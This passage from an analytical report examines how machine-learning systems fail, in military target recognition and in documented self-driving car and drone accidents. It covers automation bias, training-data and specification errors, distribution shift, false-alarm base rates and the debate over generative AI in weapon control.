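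Operators can sensibly check somewhat less when a system makes fewer errors, because each check takes just as long but is less likely to find one, and they may have other work to do. Checking less becomes overtrust when the possible harm would have justified the extra time, as it often does when the harm is a strike on a school.

### Distrust of machines

Psychologists study under-trust as algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice despite good evidence for relying on it. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people trusted a system less after it failed, even if it was normally very reliable.

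The kind of failure may also matter. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found false alarms and misses affect how people use an aid in different ways. The researchers used a simulated drone task to test whether this is because some errors are easier to notice or because they change people's trust. The distinction matters for weapons because a crew that has seen many false alarms may ignore a real alarm, while a crew may never learn that its radar missed something harmless.

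Two results suggest that people are less willing to follow a machine's advice when doing so could kill civilians. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of a study of military decisions that found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike could cause a lot of collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion. Holbrook's volunteers were less willing to change their answer when they had identified civilians than when they had identified enemies.

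Military samples also express doubts about AI in surveys. Kahn and colleagues summarise work by Lushenko and Sparrow in which military respondents trusted AI in principle but had a "conservative understanding" of how to use and oversee it. At West Point, cadets who disagreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points. Among the civilians, agreement led by about 27 points. Such answers are weak evidence by themselves, because students in Skitka's experiment underestimated the aid and followed it anyway. The cadets' answers count for more because the cadets also followed wrong advice less often than the civilians did.

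Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion because, they say, the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. This does not fit the inquiry's evidence well, since the air-warfare officer had not looked at his altitude readout and so could not have weighed and rejected it. An operator who does not look at a screen may need a better display or a quieter control room more than he needs more trust in computers.

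### From volunteers to weapon crews

Most of the volunteers were students or members of the public, and the cadets were not yet officers. Experienced operators might do better, but not necessarily. Wrong recommendations from software have made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

The stakes in these experiments were low. West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course for taking part. Holbrook and colleagues took care to make their volunteers think about the deaths of children, and people seem to have taken the task seriously, but the researchers acknowledge that the task did not resemble real military procedures and was not particularly stressful. If high stakes make people more cautious, these experiments may exaggerate how often a crew would follow wrong advice, but fear and time pressure could have the opposite effect.

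The volunteers also saw errors far more often than a weapon crew would. Half of the advice was wrong in the aircraft test, and the drone robot's opinions were random. Skitka's students had an event about every 40 seconds and a faulty output every five or six minutes. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries averaged one engagement for about every 170 days that a battery spent on duty. Crews saw other alerts too, but they had much longer to grow bored and far fewer chances to learn from mistakes. Experiments with frequent errors may therefore underestimate how much people miss when an aid almost never fails.

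Skitka's students followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, but these biases skew that figure in different directions, so it is not a reliable forecast for a missile crew. The comparisons between groups are more useful, particularly the one between aided and unaided students, because both did the same task with the same low stakes.

Experiments on individuals also leave out the institution's influence. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not operator bias. They suggest studying teams in the laboratory to test this. The volunteers in these experiments were free to ignore the machine and were often told it might be wrong, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their system without question.

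## How learning from data changes the line between code and specification

A trained target recogniser makes errors that nobody chose, unlike the experiments on automated advice, where researchers decided which recommendations would be wrong. If the recogniser mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, an engineer may read every line of its code without finding a fault, and there may also be no written rule to check.

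### How examples replace written rules

Anyone could check the invented airfield battery's rule, which was to fire on anything approaching faster than 500 metres per second. Nobody can write a comparable rule for recognising a tank in a photograph, because it would have to cover every type of tank from every angle and in any light, even when half hidden by trees or netting. The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) explains that engineers turn to machine learning because they lack such rules. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) gives the example of a pedestrian, a category that rules can define only in part, so examples have to supply the rest.

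In a system that learns from data, the training data, labels and objective make up most of the specification. The training data determine which conditions the system learns from, and the labels give the right answer for each example. The objective, a formula that scores the system's answers during training, determines which errors count and by how much. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), Kuwajima and colleagues call training data "a large indirect part of the design specification" and say they knew of no widely accepted process for designing such data.

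Engineers still write down some requirements, for example that the system must detect 95 per cent of tanks in daylight at up to three kilometres. This sets an acceptable result but not how the recogniser should treat any particular image. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is "not an adequate substitute for a specification". A written rule such as a speed limit applies to every possible object, including ones its author never imagined, whereas a training set contains a limited number of examples, and the most dangerous situations are often rare among them.

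### Wrong labels, wrong objectives and missing examples

Suppose the people who label the images mark one rocket launcher in twenty as a lorry. If testers use labels from the same team, a recogniser that copies this mistake will get a perfect score, while one that identifies every launcher correctly will appear to misidentify 5 per cent of them. Labels can also go out of date. When an army captures enemy tanks and puts them into service, a recogniser trained on the old labels will still mark them as hostile. Lavender's developers reportedly made a labelling error by including civil servants in the training data.

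The training objective can be wrong even if every label is right. If one object in 1,000 is a target, a system that never reports a target is correct 99.9 per cent of the time, so an objective that rewards only the share of correct answers pushes training towards that useless system. Engineers can penalise missed targets more heavily, but somebody then has to decide how many false alarms one missed target is worth. That is a military judgement, but a programmer may make it by default.

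The scores that testers use can have a similar flaw. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested programs that draw a box around each person or vehicle. The score depends on how much that box overlaps one drawn by a person. The labellers had included a tank's gun barrel, but a program trained on civilian pictures sometimes left it out. If the labeller's box is ten metres long and the program's box has the same height but covers only the seven-metre hull, the overlap is 70 per cent. A test that requires 75 per cent would count this as a failure, even though the program had found the tank. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such errors matter much in the field.

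Missing training examples can do more damage than an obvious gap would suggest. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used synthetic aperture radar images of the ground, which can be taken in any weather, day or night. The images showed 40 types of civilian vehicle and came from the large public collection introduced in *ATRNet-STAR* (2025). In one experiment, Shaya trained a network on images of all 40 types from a shallow angle of 15 degrees and 30 of those types from a steep angle of 60 degrees. Shaya then tested the network on steep images of the other ten types, rotating the omitted types so that each was tested this way.

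The network named 9.0 per cent of these images correctly and gave 89.5 per cent the name of one of the 30 types it had seen from that angle. When Shaya left out the steep images of all 40 types, accuracy was higher, at 22.4 per cent. Including steep images of 30 types had therefore made the other 10 harder to recognise, apparently because the network had learned to treat a steep view as a sign of those 30.

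A user would have had little warning, since the network identified 68.6 per cent of the familiar types correctly at the same angle and never answered "unknown". A weapon that made the same mistake could treat a friendly vehicle as an enemy one. But the angle of a radar image is always known, so Shaya suggests that the system refer an image to an analyst when the nearest training example for a candidate type is too far away in angle. A specification could include that requirement today, without a better network.

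### Recognisers on new ground

In an often repeated story, which Kästner calls an urban legend, a network seemed to recognise tanks but had only learned to tell bright photographs from dark ones. Radar researchers have documented a real version since 2004 using MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles that has been the field's main test for more than 25 years. Its training and test images show the vehicles in the same surroundings. Shaya blanked out either the vehicle or its surroundings, then trained and tested a modern network on what was left.

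| Test | Whole image | Surroundings only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, 10 military vehicles | 99.1% | 74.9% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, 40 civilian vehicles, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The network still identified 73.3 per cent of the vehicles when each MSTAR image was reduced to a 16-pixel frame around its edge that did not include the vehicle.

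Because Shaya trained a fresh network on the blanked images, this result proves only that the surroundings were enough to identify most vehicles, not that a network trained on whole images relies on them. Two other findings suggest that such a network does rely on them. On new scenes, the network that saw only the vehicle did better than the one that saw the whole image. And in an earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, removing the surroundings cut a trained network's accuracy from 98 to 33 per cent, nearly as much as hiding the vehicle did.

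The last row of the table measures distribution shift. Shaya trained the network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Its accuracy was 96.8 per cent on unused images from the training scenes and 22.8 per cent on the new ones. The higher figure may be inflated, because radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost duplicates, but no plausible correction would remove such a large drop. Accuracy also fell as the viewing angle moved further from those used in training. With the amount of training data held constant, it averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45.

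A standard test may also fail to distinguish between networks that will behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) popularized the term "underspecification" for this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Several solutions can fit the training data and pass the test, and nothing in the process selects the one that will work in the field.

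In Shaya's results, two networks each scored 99.1 per cent on MSTAR, one first trained on ordinary photographs and the other on about 180,000 radar images. The radar-trained network was better at exploiting the surroundings, scoring 79.2 per cent with the vehicles blanked out, against 73.3 per cent for the other. A buyer who compared only the 99.1 per cent scores would have missed this difference. Nor could the buyer have assumed that training on radar images would help on new terrain, where the radar-trained network scored 16.8 per cent and the other 22.8 per cent. The creators of the dataset, however, had found the opposite order with different training settings.

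Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of public detectors on 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles, including tanks, filmed in France and Norway. None of the detectors had been trained on these images. The best scored 29.3 per cent on average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are right. On a stricter version of the measure, none reached 10 per cent for small objects seen from the air. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised the best detector's score on aerial images from 18.7 to 25.8 per cent, but lowered its score on images taken from the ground from 29.7 to 21.9 per cent.

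These detectors had no military training data, so their scores are good evidence against assuming that a detector trained on civilian pictures will work on a battlefield. The scores do not measure the accuracy of weapons in service, whose developers presumably have better data.

An enemy can look for the conditions in which a recogniser fails and exploit them. If the recogniser relies on surroundings, the enemy can park launchers where the training images showed only lorries. The average score is then a poor guide, because the enemy chooses the cases. Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, describes a factory in Iraq in 1991 with an English sign saying that it made baby milk. The United States bombed it, saying that the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons, and people still dispute whether it was a legitimate target. The sign was meant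 for people, but a case like this would also be a problem for a learned system, because a picture of the building can't be labelled correctly for training if nobody can establish what the building was.

### Coding bugs around the model

A trained model is only one part of a weapon's software. Ordinary code reads the sensor, converts units, prepares the image and sends the model's output to a screen, and any of these steps can contain a bug.

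Suppose engineers train a recogniser on speeds in metres per second and later connect a radar that reports knots. This is the same mistake as in the invented battery example, but it is harder to notice because there is no written speed limit to compare the numbers with.

Image preparation carries the same risk. Shaya's program adjusts the contrast of every image before the network receives it. If a weapon's program skipped that step, the network would receive images unlike those it was trained on, and its accuracy would probably fall. An investigator might diagnose distribution shift and ask for more training data, even though restoring the step could fix the fault.

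Researchers have found many faults of this kind in civilian software. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova and colleagues examined 1,059 online posts and problem reports and interviewed 20 developers, then checked the results with 21 more. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), their list has 92 types of fault. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) divides such bugs into those that arise in the program that builds the model, in the code that uses it, and in the underlying software framework.

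*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) breaks down 25 faults from one collection by type. They include three missing preparation steps, two wrong objectives and one case of data in the wrong shape. The researchers selected these faults for an experiment, so the numbers don't show how common each type is, and none of this work covers weapons. It does show that coding bugs still occur in systems that learn from data.

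Some of these bugs are hard to detect because the program still runs. A mistake in the training code may produce a less accurate model, which looks the same as one trained on poor data. Investigators therefore need to check the code before they blame the data.

Developers also use "fault" more broadly than "coding bug". Seven of the 25, the largest group, concerned settings that control training, such as how far each correction moves the model's numbers. If a programmer types 0.01 when the design calls for 0.001, that is a coding bug, but if the team chose 0.01 and it turned out badly, the code did what they intended.

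### Specification error or performance shortfall?

Kästner makes the best case for treating a model's failures as specification errors. He argues that the learned model can itself be considered a specification derived from data. Training resembles an engineer interviewing users and generalising from their answers, and turning the finished model into a running program is usually straightforward. A wrong answer then means that the derived specification does not fit the problem, so Kästner recommends avoiding the term "model bug". This view directs attention to the labels, the examples and the system's purpose, where most of the failures described above began.

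The opposing view is that a model can fail to meet a good requirement. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, distinguish a detector with a badly chosen range, which is a specification problem, from one that detects too few obstacles, which is a performance problem. The ISO standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) makes a similar distinction. Suppose a contract requires a recogniser to find 95 per cent of tanks in snow. The team collects thousands of correctly labelled snow images, chooses a sensible objective and writes code without bugs. The recogniser still finds only 80 per cent, even though nobody can identify an error in the specification.

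Asking whether better data would have produced a better model is a useless test of whether the data were inadequate, because the answer is nearly always yes. The argument that a rule never to fire would have saved the Tornado has the same weakness.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) supports the separate category by tracing wrong outputs to weaknesses in the trained model that certain inputs expose. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) notes that many experts would instead call misclassification a feature of machine learning. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines a bug more broadly, as any imperfection, including one in the data, that keeps a system from meeting the required conditions. This definition is convenient for testers, who want to find every problem, but it groups a missing line of code with a tank mislabelled in the training data,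 although different people have to fix them.

A separate category for performance shortfalls is more useful for the same reason. A shortfall may call for a better sensor, a different kind of model or a ban on using the weapon in snow, and rewriting an already correct requirement would not help. In this report, therefore, the specification of a learned system includes its written requirements and the data, labels and objective that stand in for unwritten ones. A fault in any of these that somebody could have identified at the time is a specification error. A performance shortfall is a failure to meet a stated requirement when both the specification and the code were sound.

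| What happened | Classification |
|---|---|
| The weapon's program skips a preparation step used in training | Coding bug |
| Labels mark captured tanks as hostile | Specification error |
| The requirement covers snow, but the training images do not | Specification error |
| Both cover snow, the code is sound, and the recogniser finds 80% instead of 95% | Performance shortfall |
| The recogniser meets the 95% requirement and misses one tank | No fault, unless 95% was too low for the task |
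| An enemy uses a trick that nobody could have foreseen | Enemy action, outside the scheme |

In the fifth case, a single miss cannot breach a requirement that allows one miss in twenty, but the requirement may still be incomplete. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that one missed detection is often harmless, while a run of them during an approach can cause a collision. A detector that misses 50 frames in 1,000 meets a 95 per cent requirement whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. At 25 frames a second, 50 consecutive misses would hide an object for two seconds.

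### When most alerts are false

A recogniser can meet its written requirement and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alert. Suppose it detects 95 per cent of real targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else, and that one object in 1,000 is a target. Among 100,000 objects there are 100 targets:

real alerts: 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alerts: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

share of alerts that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

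A crew that accepts every alert will therefore be wrong about 91 per cent of the time. Better detection would hardly help, since even if the recogniser found all 100 targets, only about 9 per cent of alerts would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to 49 per cent. Distribution shift can also increase the false-alarm rate, and at 3 per cent only about 3 alerts in 100 would be real.

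The code in this example is sound, and the model performs as required. If the designers knew how rare targets would be and intended crews to act on each alert, the 1 per cent limit was a specification error. A crew that knows the same facts and fires on the alert alone is also overtrusting the system. Telling operators the detection rate but not the share of alerts expected to be false makes overtrust more likely.

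### The dispute over generative AI in weapon control

Most target recognisers sort images or radar tracks into categories. Generative AI produces new text, images or sound, and sometimes makes things up, which developers call hallucination. Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, wants governments and other organisations to prohibit the use of generative AI to "control, direct, guide or govern any weapon" until people can predict when it will hallucinate.

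She cites studies in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, fabricated 28.6 per cent of its answers in a test on scientific writing and a related system fabricated 58 per cent in legal analysis. She argues that made-up information adds to the already great uncertainty of combat. She does not think human supervision would solve the problem, because operators would have too many false reports to check in too little time, and overloaded operators are prone to automation bias. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, also considers these models too inaccurate for targeting, and thinks that arguments over AI companies' "red lines" distract from that inaccuracy.

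The error rates are the weakest part of Cummings's case. Most of them come from models that are several generations old, and none was measured on a weapon. She also says that neural networks give a different output each time they run on the same input, but Kästner notes that most trained models are deterministic in use. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt because developers add randomness, which they can reduce or remove.

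Cummings's argument about supervision holds up better, because it does not require a high error rate. In the example above, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent made nine in ten alerts wrong. But that example involved an ordinary recogniser, so the argument applies to far more than generative AI. Cummings accepts much of this, writing that every safety-critical system built on neural networks needs human supervision until its errors are predictable.

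There seems to be no detailed published reply to her paper, but she raises the main objection herself. Developers discover many failures only when a system is used in the real world, as they did with self-driving cars that braked for objects that were not there. If companies could test generative AI weapons only in simulation, finding the faults would take much longer and might be impossible. In response, she proposes physical test ranges and a national research programme on hallucination. Ranges would expose some failures without endangering the public, though they could not include every trick an enemy might try.

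Others disagree with Cummings about the remedy. She quotes Elbaum and Panter, who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that AI should work "without excessive human intervention when the shooting starts". *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for rules based on technical knowledge. A ban would also have to define clearly what it covers. The language model in Maven can influence what people decide to attack, though it does not fire anything itself. Cummings would exclude this use too, because she considers generative AI unready for weapons "even as an assistive tool".

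Hallucination also fits the classification rule. A language model learns largely by predicting likely text, and likely text can be false. If commanders use such a model for a task that requires true statements, and nobody has specified how to check them, a false statement is a specification error even though the model did what its training rewarded.

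## Failure records of self-driving cars and unmanned vessels

Few failures of weapons that use machine learning are public, but self-driving cars use similar technology and their failures are much better documented. Their trained models recognise objects and often predict where those objects will go, and ordinary code turns the results into steering and braking. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes and safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, which publishes many of the documents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates selected accidents in more depth.

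### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

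Instead, Uber's software repeatedly switched her label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it stopped using the record of where she had been. A program needs at least two positions to work out how something is moving, so after each switch the software had only one position and could not calculate her speed. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

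It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was then travelling at 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from her. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, so even if the brakes had reached that limit at once, the car would have needed more room to stop:

19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

The software never braked hard. Uber worried that false alarms would cause needless emergency stops, so it designed the software to hold back braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the driver took over. Nothing alerted the driver during that second. If the permitted braking still could not prevent a collision, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

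The system logged no failures and each of these steps followed the design, so there is no sign of a coding bug. A better specification would probably have saved her. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber had an interest in saying so, but Volvo's simulations support the claim. In them, the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's system disabled in self-driving mode, avoided the collision in 17 of 20 runs and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three, assuming ideal sensors.

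The driver could probably have prevented the death too. She looked down six seconds before impact and kept looking down for five. She had been looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and according to Fortune she was watching a video. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB identified her inattention as the probable cause, described it as a typical effect of complacency about automation, and listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

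That ranking is open to question. Uber knew its software was unfinished and relied on the driver as the main safeguard against its faults, yet less than five months before the crash it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Laboratory studies of monitoring give good reason to expect that some drivers in that job will look away. The specification error is therefore the stronger candidate for the main cause, with overtrust contributing, although the driver was watching a video, which goes well beyond an ordinary lapse.

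### The Cruise car that drove on

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet as it pulled over. She survived. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the accident from reports Cruise commissioned, including a technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent.

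The taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman crossed in front of it, because a trained model had correctly predicted that she would clear its lane before it arrived. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. After clearing the taxi's lane, the woman stopped in the next one, where the other car struck her. The taxi's software lost track of her, and she entered its lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. Exponent calculated that braking when she entered the lane would have avoided contact, but the software sent the braking command about half a second later.

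After a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, its software wrongly recorded a collision with the side of the taxi. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports that the taxi also failed to detect where the woman was and misjudged its own position, and that these errors led it to continue instead of making an emergency stop. It moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already dragging her by then. It stopped only because her body made a wheel slip and the software detected the abnormal motion.

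Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent identified no hardware or software failure and concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman is more critical, pointing out that almost five seconds before the taxi hit the woman, its predictions for her and the other car were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility.

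The dragging would not have happened if the taxi had been forbidden to move after hitting a possible person until remote staff had checked. Engineers could have written that rule without foreseeing this exact accident, so the main cause was a specification error. The lost tracking and the false side impact may have been performance shortfalls, but nobody can tell without Cruise's requirements, which are not public. The misjudged position was bad input. Operator overtrust played no part, because nobody was supervising the taxi continuously.

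### Tesla drivers who did not brake

Tesla's Autopilot controls speed and steering but requires the driver to supervise constantly. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. As NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains, the investigators set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not fully engaged. They sorted the remaining 467 by how the crash happened:

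| Type of crash | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 |
| The driver apparently switched off automatic steering by accident | 111 |

The first group included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), an attentive driver could have seen the danger for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data to measure this. A car at 70 mph covers about 156 metres in that time, more than twice the distance it needs to stop under firm braking. In 82 per cent of 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

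These drivers had met Tesla's own requirements for staying engaged, so the requirements were too weak to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA also found that Autopilot resisted a driver's attempts to steer and then switched automatic steering off, whereas rival systems let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. The agency thought the name "Autopilot" could lead people to trust the system too much. Together, these features produced what it called a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do.

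The findings contain no evidence of a coding bug. Many of the crashes involved both a specification error in the attention checks and a driver who should have reacted. The number of those drivers who overtrusted Autopilot is less certain, because people also look at their phones in ordinary cars and NHTSA's count has no comparison group of unassisted drivers. The accidental switch-offs involve a different mistake. A driver who thinks the car is still steering has misunderstood its mode, just as the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" misunderstood theirs.

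Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot in December 2023 to strengthen its warnings to drivers. NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 and opened another into whether the recall had worked.

### Waymo's recalls

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses still had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software had long included a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, it sometimes classed a waiting taxi as being in the bus's way, so the taxi moved.

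A software release triggered a dormant conflict between two of Waymo's driving rules, one against blocking a bus and one to stay put. Waymo fixed this by stopping the first rule from taking priority over the second, which suggests a specification error. It would be a coding bug if Waymo's design had already ranked the rules correctly and a programmer had reversed them, but the cause field on the recall form is blank. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

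*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email NHTSA sent to Waymo on 24 November, cited 19 school bus violations that schools in Austin, Texas, had documented. A year later, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had been adequate and said most of the incidents had happened after it.

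One of the later incidents had a different mechanism. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The human error was the reverse of overtrust, because the car had correctly waited until the worker gave it a wrong answer. Letting one mistaken answer release the car may also have been a specification error.

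Two more recalls in 2026 concerned how the cars responded to hazards on faster roads. In April, an empty Waymo taxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed down. The fault was therefore in how the software responded to the water it had detected. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its vehicles away from places and weather where they might encounter such floods.

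The other recall followed 13 incidents in April and May in which taxis drove into freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo blamed wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zones. Wrong priorities would be a specification error, while poor recognition could be a specification error or a performance shortfall. Waymo's remedy changed both and had reached every affected vehicle by 29 June.

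Waymo's taxis entered closed freeway lanes again that autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, counts at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated the software, and three more within days of the update. Waymo then issued another recall, days after California had barred its cars from freeways, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. A second recall filed the same day concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the two recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. The failures after the update suggest that Waymo had corrected only some of the conditions that led to the behaviour.

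### Counting causes on the road

| Case | Code | Design or training | Human monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | No bug found | Ignored jaywalkers, discarded tracking history, held back braking | Driver looked away |
| Cruise, 2023 | No failure found | Moved after a collision without a check for a trapped person | None on board |
| Tesla, 2018–2023 | No bug described | Weak checks on attention | Many drivers reacted late or not at all |
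| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Bug possible | Put the wrong rule first | None on board |
| Waymo, Austin, January 2026 | Unknown | May have relied too much on one remote answer | Remote worker gave a wrong answer |
| Waymo, flood, 2026 | No bug described | Slowed instead of stopping | None on board |
| Waymo, construction zones, 2026 | Unknown | Wrong priorities, poor recognition or both | None on board |

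None of the seven cases has a confirmed coding bug, and a design or training problem is at least plausible in all of them. But companies wrote most of the technical accounts, and outsiders cannot inspect the code. The failures also got past testing, which catches many ordinary bugs.

In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues analysed manufacturers' reports to California of 5,328 disengagements, in which the software or the safety driver ended self-driving. They used keywords in each written description to assign it a type of fault, and attributed 64 per cent to the machine-learning systems that perceive the surroundings and make driving decisions. This method identifies which part failed but not why, so a missing line of code in the perception software and a badly chosen set of training images would both count towards the 64 per cent.

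Cummings, who wants to ban generative AI from weapon control, proposes a broader scheme in *A Taxonomy for AI Hazard Analysis*, based on the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. The original layers concern people and organisations, and Cummings adds four for AI: oversight, design, maintenance and testing. Waymo's August 2025 release fits under maintenance, because a change to working software exposed an old conflict. The scheme is useful for showing where an organisation could have caught a problem, but it does not replace the distinction between code and specification, since a programmer's slip and a badly chosen rule can both pass through the design layer.

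### Drone boats, Anduril's tests and drones in Ukraine

Military unmanned systems have a much thinner public record. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second boat ran into the stalled one and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, another drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, but he was rescued.

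A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other suppliers. It is unclear from the public accounts whether these breakdowns came from a coding bug, where one program departed from an agreed interface, or a specification error, where the agreement left something out.

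The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 on several failures involving Anduril. In a Navy exercise that May, more than a dozen drone boats using its software failed to carry out commands and sat idle. A ground test damaged the engine of its Fury unmanned jet, and a test of its Anvil counter-drone system started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Ukrainian soldiers stopped using its Altius drones in 2024 after some had crashed or missed their targets. Anduril regards such failures as a normal part of developing weapons, which is a fair reply about tests meant to find faults but less so about drones already in combat. Too few details have been reported to attribute any of these failures to coding bugs or specification errors, and none is known to have involved operator overtrust.

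Drones with automatic terminal guidance come closer to the Patriot's problem of hitting the wrong target. A pilot chooses a target on a video screen, and software then tracks it and steers the drone through the final approach, even if jamming cuts the radio link. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. This estimate does not cover how many of the drones that missed their target hit something else.

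There appears to be no publicly confirmed case in Ukraine of such software switching away from the pilot's chosen target and hitting the wrong one. This absence is weak evidence that it has not happened, because the drone destroys itself, the video often cuts out before impact, and the wreckage may look the same whether the software switched targets or the pilot chose badly.

### From roads to weapons

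Self-driving car records are more useful for showing how learned systems fail than for estimating how often weapons will fail. Other road users rarely try to deceive a car's sensors, whereas an enemy will look for conditions the designers did not plan for. Weapons are therefore likely to meet more unforeseen conditions, and a larger distribution shift, than cars on familiar streets. Cars can also usually stop when the software's confidence is low. An air-defence battery that holds fire may let a missile through, so its designers have no equally safe default.

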